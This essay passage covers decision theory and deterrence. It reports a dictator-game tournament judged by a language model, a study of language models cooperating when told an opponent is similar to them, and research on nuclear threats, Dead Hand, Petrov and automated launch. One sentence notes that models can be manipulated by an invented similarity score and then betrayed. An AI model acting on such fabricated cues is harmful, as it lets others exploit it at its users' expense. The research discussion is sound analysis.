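Glass replaced programs with short documents in plain English. In each round of the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, a dictator has 60 units and either splits them equally with a recipient or keeps them all. The recipient has no say, but the dictator's decision can depend on the recipient's document. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and works out which choice the dictator's strategy requires.

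Each of the nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including a copy of itself, for a total of 81 decisions. Glass scored an amount v as ln(1 + v), so extra units are worth less to someone who already has many. Sharing lowers the dictator's score by about 0.68 and raises the recipient's by about 3.43. A strategy can therefore share five times for each additional dictator this persuades to share with it, without losing overall.

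| Strategy | When it shares | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | If the recipient would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | If the recipient is cooperative but not overly generous | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | If the recipient would share with someone who always shares | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | If the recipient reciprocates cooperation | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | If the recipient seems cooperative or kind | 55.62 |
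| Universalizability | If copies of the recipient's strategy would share with each other | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | If the recipient's decisions depend on whom it faces | 52.86 |
| Generous | Always | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.43 |

The two strategies that ignored the recipient's document came last. The top three were the only ones that no other strategy weakly dominated. Glass had two more language models judge the same pairs, and they agreed with the original decisions in 79 and 78 of the 81 cases.

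Two of the most successful strategies, the Cooperation coalition and Chivalry, take from each other, although both reward cooperation and punish selfishness. The coalition takes from Generous because Generous rewards selfish players, and Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous. Glass suggests that a first meeting between civilizations might fail in this way, as a clash between "two enforcers of nearly identical moral codes". The conflict between the two strategies resembles the war between Kokotajlo's AI systems, with much lower stakes.

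Glass also modelled how a population would change if successful strategies became more common. Of 2,000 random starting mixtures, 79.6% came to be dominated by Mirror, Conditional cooperator and the Cooperation coalition, and Generous nearly disappeared. In the other 20.4%, Chivalry and Generous survived and the coalition nearly disappeared. Almost everyone shares in both outcomes. Which one occurs depends mostly on how common Generous and the coalition were at the start.

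Some of the cooperation came from the judge, a language model. When Mirror meets Mirror, its rule allows either both players to share or both to take. The judge chose sharing, which Glass thinks is probably what someone writing such a strategy would intend. The results also depend on how value is measured. If 60 units were worth exactly twice as much as 30, sharing would create no surplus, and cooperating would no longer have an advantage.

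Glass treats the game as rewarding functional over causal reasoning, because a dictator who reasons causally in each round would always take. But the players choose their documents before anyone reads them, and each player's choice affects how others treat that player. A follower of CDT choosing a document could therefore pick Mirror for ordinary causal reasons.

The tournament also provides little evidence about deterrence. A dictator who punishes a selfish recipient keeps all 60 units, so he profits from punishing, whereas the defender is worse off if she retaliates. The dictator instead gives up units when he shares with a recipient who has no power to respond. This most resembles the hitchhiker paying his driver, so the results are evidence for the value of visible assurances, not of threats.

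### Language models told that they are alike

Followers of EDT and FDT may cooperate with someone who reasons as they do, even if neither can read the other's plan. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models behave this way. The researchers gave nine models a one-off prisoner's dilemma, told them to maximize their own points, and stated that the other player's decision-making was X% similar to theirs. They collected ten responses from each model at each value of X, from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

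When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o betrayed the other player almost every time. When given a similarity score, six of the nine models went from never cooperating at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini betrayed the other player at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity (70% of the time), then stopped cooperating as the score rose further. GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout.

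A simple calculation explains much of this. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as you with probability b and otherwise betrays you. With the payoffs given earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is worth 2b and betraying is worth 1, so switching to cooperation is better once b exceeds 1/2. Kundu and colleagues build an equilibrium concept on this idea, in which a player who considers changing her strategy expects similar players to change theirs too. When they raised the benefit of the other player's cooperation by 3 or 7 points, the threshold fell to about 20% or 10% respectively. Three of the models then cooperated almost always once the score reached a level between 10% and 30%.

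The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. It nearly always cited the model's own payoffs and seldom the welfare of both players. As the score rose, it more often included the argument that players who think alike will reach the same answer and should therefore pick the best shared one. GPT 5.4 mini's reasoning tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice the model couldn't influence, as CDT does.

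The researchers also tried chicken, with the same payoffs as in the table of the two drivers, and found that similarity mattered mostly at low scores. This is roughly what one would expect, because a little similarity is enough to make going straight unattractive. If the other driver makes the same choice as you with probability b and otherwise yields, going straight is worth 1 − 11b, which is negative when b is above 1/11. But this reasoning applies to drivers in the same position, and doesn't show which of two dissimilar parties, such as a blackmailer and a victim, should give way.

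It is less clear that the models understood why similarity matters. A similarity score is a reason to cooperate only if it is evidence of how the other player will choose. In a further experiment, the researchers told five of the models how the score had supposedly been produced. Whether it came from moral dilemmas, science questions or personality tests made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores based on random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly disregarded those random scores, but at a score of 100% they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively. Someone could exploit models like these by inventing a high score and betraying them when they cooperate.

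## How real nuclear threats are made credible

Kavka, Lewis and Gauthier argued about a defender who either will retaliate or won't, and an attacker who can tell which. But real nuclear threats are usually vague, several people would have a part in carrying them out, and the other side can only guess what those people would do. In one respect this makes deterrence easier than the philosophers' case suggests, because an attacker with a great deal to lose can be deterred without being sure of retaliation.

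### Leaving something to chance

Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a threat too terrible to carry out deliberately might still work if it created a risk of disaster that nobody fully controlled. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two mountain climbers on one rope. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, where she might slip, and the other may give in to get her away from it.

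The risk of retaliation can be quite small and still deter an attack. In the worked deterrence game, where the attacker stands to gain 10 or lose 100, any chance of retaliation above 1/11 (about 9%) deters him. Denis Healey, Britain's defence minister from 1964 to 1970, said that a 5% chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians, though it took 95% to reassure the Europeans. A 5% chance is enough if the attacker would lose more than 19 times what he stands to gain, which might well be true in a nuclear war.

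A small risk of retaliation also harms the defender less. After an attack, certain retaliation would leave her 10 worse off, while a 1/11 chance of it would leave her less than 1 worse off on average. But in the simple game she still gains nothing by taking that risk, so by backward induction she still yields.

Real crises usually continue after the first move, and the attacker can still withdraw. Suppose each day of a standoff carries a 1% chance of nuclear war. Over ten days the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, so an attacker who foresaw a standoff of that length would do better not to start one. Once it has begun, though, both sides face only the risk of the remaining days. Each hopes the other will back down first, which is why Schelling described brinkmanship as a "competition in risk taking". A defender who follows causal decision theory (CDT) can take part in this, since raising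 the risk may cause the attacker to withdraw.

Brams and Kilgour, in *Optimal Deterrence*, model the superpowers' position as a version of chicken in which either side can attack first and each can threaten to retaliate with some probability. In one kind of equilibrium, one side attacks and the other puts up with it. In another, neither attacks, because each threatens retaliation with a high enough probability. In a companion analysis, they found that a side that has suffered a first strike can restore the peaceful equilibrium by threatening to move, with a probability above some threshold, to the outcome that is worst for both. The attacker's rational reply is then to back off. This works only if the attacker can undo the attack, for example by withdrawing an army that has crossed a border, so it doesn't apply once a city has been destroyed.

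Frank Zagare and Kilgour later argued in *Perfect Deterrence* (2000) that classical deterrence theory is inconsistent. It assumes that leaders are rational and that nuclear war is the worst outcome for both sides, yet deterrent threats work only if the attacker fears that a rational leader will choose nuclear war. In their own theory, leaders' preferences can vary, and a threat is credible to the extent that the other side thinks the threatener would rather carry it out than back down.

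Suppose that some defenders in the worked game care enough about revenge to value retaliating at −40, above the −50 they get from yielding. If the attacker can't tell which defenders these are, but thinks they make up more than one in eleven, he leaves all defenders alone. The arithmetic is the same as for a threat left to chance, but nobody has to act against her own preferences. Vengeful defenders would want to retaliate, and the others are safe because the attacker might mistake them for vengeful ones. This seems a better account of most threats than the idea that a rational leader would choose the worst outcome. But a defender whom everyone knows to be peaceful gets no protection this way, and it is doubtful that many governments would prefer all-out nuclear war to backing down.

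### Giving the defender something she would do

A defender can also make a threat credible by adding an option it would be willing to use. American policy in the 1950s was "massive retaliation", which meant answering unspecified acts of Soviet aggression with the whole US nuclear arsenal. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, a military review that President Kennedy started in 1961 judged the policy neither credible nor morally satisfying. Kennedy wanted choices besides "inglorious retreat or unlimited retaliation". His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and McNamara's staff began dividing the single huge strike into a variety of smaller ones.

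If the defender in the worked game is given a limited response that leaves her with −45 and the attacker with −20, she now prefers responding to an attack over yielding, which would leave her with −50. The attacker foresees this and does not attack. The threat is therefore subgame perfect, and she doesn't need a vow, a machine or a vengeful temper to make it credible.

The obvious worry is that a limited war might not stay limited. Let w be the probability that it grows into the full exchange, which leaves her with −60 and him with −100. Responding is then worth

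−45(1 − w) − 60w = −45 − 15w

to her, and she still prefers it to yielding as long as w is below one third. Up to that point, the danger of escalation makes the threat more frightening to him without making it incredible. Above it, she is back with a threat she would rather not carry out. The remedy therefore depends on a judgement about how wars grow, and nobody has much evidence about nuclear ones.

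### Orders given in advance

A government can also settle the response before an attack, so that its leaders don't have to choose afterwards. The mildest way is to let subordinates decide. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons in various circumstances, according to *Out of the Loop*. Delegation can make a threat more credible if an officer would be less deterred by the consequences than the president, or if the officer would survive an attack that killed the president.

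*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as "Dead Hand", worked. Once somebody had switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one, it checked for a communications link to the leadership. If the link was dead, it passed authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. It did not fire the missiles by itself, despite its reputation as a doomsday machine. Some form of it may still be active.

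Perimeter removed the leaders' choice only if an attack had already killed them or cut them off. It mainly affected an attacker who doubted that the Soviet Union *could* retaliate once its leadership was destroyed. Whether it *would* retaliate then depended on the official in the bunker, who had the same reasons against a pointless massacre as the leaders he replaced. He might have been angrier, or more used to obeying orders, but he still had a choice. Moscow also kept the system secret during the Cold War, so it could hardly work as a visible precommitment. It might still have been useful because leaders who expect a response even if they die have less reason to launch in a hurry on an uncertain warning.

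On taking office, each British prime minister writes instructions to the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines. Each crew keeps its "letter of last resort" in a safe and opens it only if an attack has destroyed the government at home. By most accounts, the letter can tell the commander to retaliate, hold back, use their own judgement or put themselves under an ally's command. The contents are secret, and officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

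The letter takes the decision away from anyone in London at the time of the attack, though the commander must still carry out the order. Because the letter is secret, its contents cannot influence the attacker as a machine he could inspect would. A prime minister writing it is much like the defender who sets a secret machine without knowing whether an attack is coming. A follower of CDT would write whatever order would do the most good after an attack. If retaliation would achieve nothing, she would tell the commander to hold back, and Britain would be no less safe. A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) might order retaliation, because a hostile government may have worked out what someone who reasons as she does would write. But foreign governments know a prime minister mostly from her speeches and conduct, and this probably does not give them the kind of model of her reasoning that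 FDT requires.

The attacker's uncertainty about the letter protects the country, and a prime minister can reduce that uncertainty through public statements. *Nuclear Deterrence Needs to Account for Domestic Politics* (Seitz and Sukin, 2026) gives the example of Jeremy Corbyn, who led the British opposition from 2015 to 2020 and said he would not authorise the use of nuclear weapons if he became prime minister. If an attacker believed him, keeping the letter secret would have gained him little.

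Seitz and Sukin argue that analysts have focused too much on weapons, treaties and troop deployments as signs of resolve, and too little on the politician who would have to decide. In their survey experiment, public opinion affected how people interpreted nuclear signals, particularly those from democracies, and people weighed a leader's psychology and ideology heavily. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use* (2025) describes a related experiment with British parliamentarians and with British and American government employees. Public support for using nuclear weapons made other countries' nuclear threats seem more credible to them. Both results suggest that people judge a threat partly by predicting what the person behind it would do. The attacker in the philosophers' cases does this too, but with a brain scan, which is much more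 precise evidence than people have in practice.

### A mistake that nobody can stop

An officer who might refuse to launch weakens a threat, but he can also stop a mistake. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely indicated that an American nuclear strike was on its way. Stanislav Petrov, the key officer on duty, thought the computer was wrong and did not report the warning to his superiors. If he had, the leadership might have ordered retaliation against an attack that never happened. (Perimeter looked for explosions, not launches, so this alarm alone would not have triggered it.)

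Invented figures in the units of the worked game show how the costs compare. Suppose that a defender without any retaliatory system has a 1% chance of being attacked each year, and that a machine certain to retaliate lowers this to 0.1%. Her expected yearly loss from attacks is then

no machine: 0.01 × 50 = 0.5

machine: 0.001 × 60 = 0.06

The machine saves her 0.44 a year. If she would lose 60 in an accidental war, the machine is worth having only if it starts one less than once every 136 years or so.

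Suppose the machine's sensors give a false alarm once every twenty years. If nobody can overrule the machine, she loses an expected 0.05 × 60 = 3 a year to accidents, nearly seven times what it saves. An officer who catches nine false alarms in ten cuts this loss to 0.3. He might also refuse to launch after a real attack, but in the worked game that does little harm. Even if he would refuse half the time, the attacker expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45 from attacking, and so holds back.

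The argument from chance therefore counts against full automation. If a modest probability of retaliation is enough to deter an attacker, the defender gives up a safeguard by automating and gains certainty she doesn't need. This doesn't hold if an officer would almost certainly refuse to retaliate, or if the attacker has so much to gain that only near-certain retaliation would stop him.

The officer's value depends on his willingness to doubt the computer. Schwartz and Horowitz discuss automation bias, people's tendency to trust computers too much, which might lead the next officer in Petrov's position to believe a false alarm. They add that an automated system may act too quickly for anyone to intervene, that hackers could set it off, and that a system based on machine learning would have hardly any real data on nuclear war to train on. The United States, China, Britain and France have all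 made some public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but Russia has not.

### An experiment on removing later choice

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find a threat more believable when a machine would carry it out. They asked British respondents to imagine that it is 2030, Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. In this scenario, Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

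In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, Russia's artificial intelligence systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and the automated version also said that the system was switched on. The wording for the first sample also stressed that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence for the later samples to make the test harder.

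| Sample | Versions each person read | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO acts, automated compared with human control | Support for NATO acting, automated compared with human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | one | 12.3 percentage points higher | lower |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | one | higher | no significant difference |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | both, in random order | no significant difference (about 39% for each) | about 9 percentage points lower |

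The differences are in percentage points, so a rise of 12.3 points from a 40% chance would take it to 52.3%. In the first public sample, 20% strongly opposed NATO acting when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% for the other version. Even so, between 42% and 47% of that sample supported acting, depending on the version.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an August 2026 article for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz write that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. This simplifies their findings. The public consistently found the automated threat more credible, but was clearly more willing to back down in only one of the two samples. The MPs were more willing to back down but did not find the threat more credible.

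The MPs' answers are hard to explain if people back down because they believe a threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their 39% estimate when a computer was involved, and so wanted to avoid the worst outcome. An agent who maximizes expected utility would not reason this way, since a 39% chance counts the same however unsure she is of it. They also suggest that MPs would find it easier to justify retreat to voters if they could point to an unprecedented machine. If so, automation gives the target an excuse to back down without changing the forecast. The sample is also small, so 9 points is roughly ten MPs.

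The answers about accidents raise a different problem. People in the first public sample thought Russia over 13 percentage points more likely to use nuclear weapons by mistake, even if NATO kept out, when the system was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz think this fear might encourage a target to back down. But a danger that remains after backing down is a poor reason to do so. What NATO would gain by keeping out is the difference between the chance of nuclear use if it acts and the chance if it doesn't. Automation raised both chances by about the same amount, so on these averages it gave NATO no greater reason to comply. (The MPs saw no significant difference in the risk of accidents.)

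The scenario included confirmation from intelligence agencies, so the experiment also left out much of what makes such a threat hard to make credible. A real government would have to convince its opponents that the machine existed, that it had been switched on, and that nobody would switch it off. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government might stage a demonstration or make public statements that would be embarrassing to retract. Survey answers also don't show what a cabinet would do with missiles pointed at it.

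Within those limits, the experiment suggests that the public finds a threat more believable when it leaves less to a later choice. It doesn't show whether carrying out such a threat would be rational. In the automated version nobody has to choose to carry it out, and in the other version respondents were predicting what Putin would do, not judging what he ought to do. Followers of CDT, evidential decision theory and FDT can all accept the results, since they can all agree that a machine an opponent believes in is useful, in this scenario to an invader.

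### Vague threats and the historical record

Schwartz and Horowitz also gave some respondents a vaguer threat that did not explicitly mention using nuclear weapons. It was less credible and less effective than either explicit version. Governments nonetheless tend to prefer vagueness. George Perkovich explains in a January 2026 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment that leaders may not know what they intend to do, may want to keep their options open, and may fear losing credibility if they don't carry out an explicit threat. A lawyer for the American command in charge of nuclear war planning wrote that US policy had always been to avoid direct nuclear threats. Most nuclear powers avoid the kind of irreversible commitment that a driver makes by throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken.

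This makes it hard to count threats, let alone work out which ones succeeded. The broadcaster Voice of America counted 135 Russian "nuclear threats" between February 2022 and December 2024. Perkovich thinks that most were frightening allusions or symbolic gestures that didn't change the readiness of Russia's nuclear forces. But at least once, in September and October 2022, public and secret evidence indicated that Russian military leaders were preparing for the possible use of smaller nuclear weapons to stop Ukrainian advances. An opponent who had learned to ignore all such threats because so many were empty might have made a terrible mistake that autumn.

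Ukraine has defied at least one stated nuclear threat. Russian doctrine had long held that a conventional attack on Russia's nuclear forces could bring a nuclear response. In June 2025, Ukrainian agents hid drones in lorries near Russian air bases and launched them at aircraft that included bombers capable of carrying nuclear weapons. Ukraine estimates that they destroyed at least ten bombers. The threat did not stop Ukraine, which is what backward induction would predict if carrying it out would have hurt Russia more than it helped. The raid is weak evidence about threats to answer a nuclear attack, where the stakes are far higher. Digi24's *Mitul bombei atomice*, a Romanian report on an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, therefore goes too far in presenting the raid as evidence of a wider trend in which nuclear deterrence doesn't work.

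Even a long list of such episodes would give a distorted picture, because a threat that works completely leaves no crisis to record. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser (2026) make a related criticism of the debate over threats meant to make an opponent give something up. They call it misleading because it takes too little account of "strategic selection". Governments choose when to make threats, and their opponents choose when to provoke them, partly by predicting what the other side will do. The cases in the historical record are therefore not a fair sample of the threats that could have been made.

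The same difficulty affects comparisons between policies. Brookings' *Nuclear credibility in theory and in practice* (September 2026) examines whether some American nuclear strategies are associated with more nuclear crises than others. Such an association could arise because a strategy deters or provokes opponents. It could also arise because presidents choose tougher strategies when they already expect trouble, much as people who carry umbrellas get rained on more often than people who don't.
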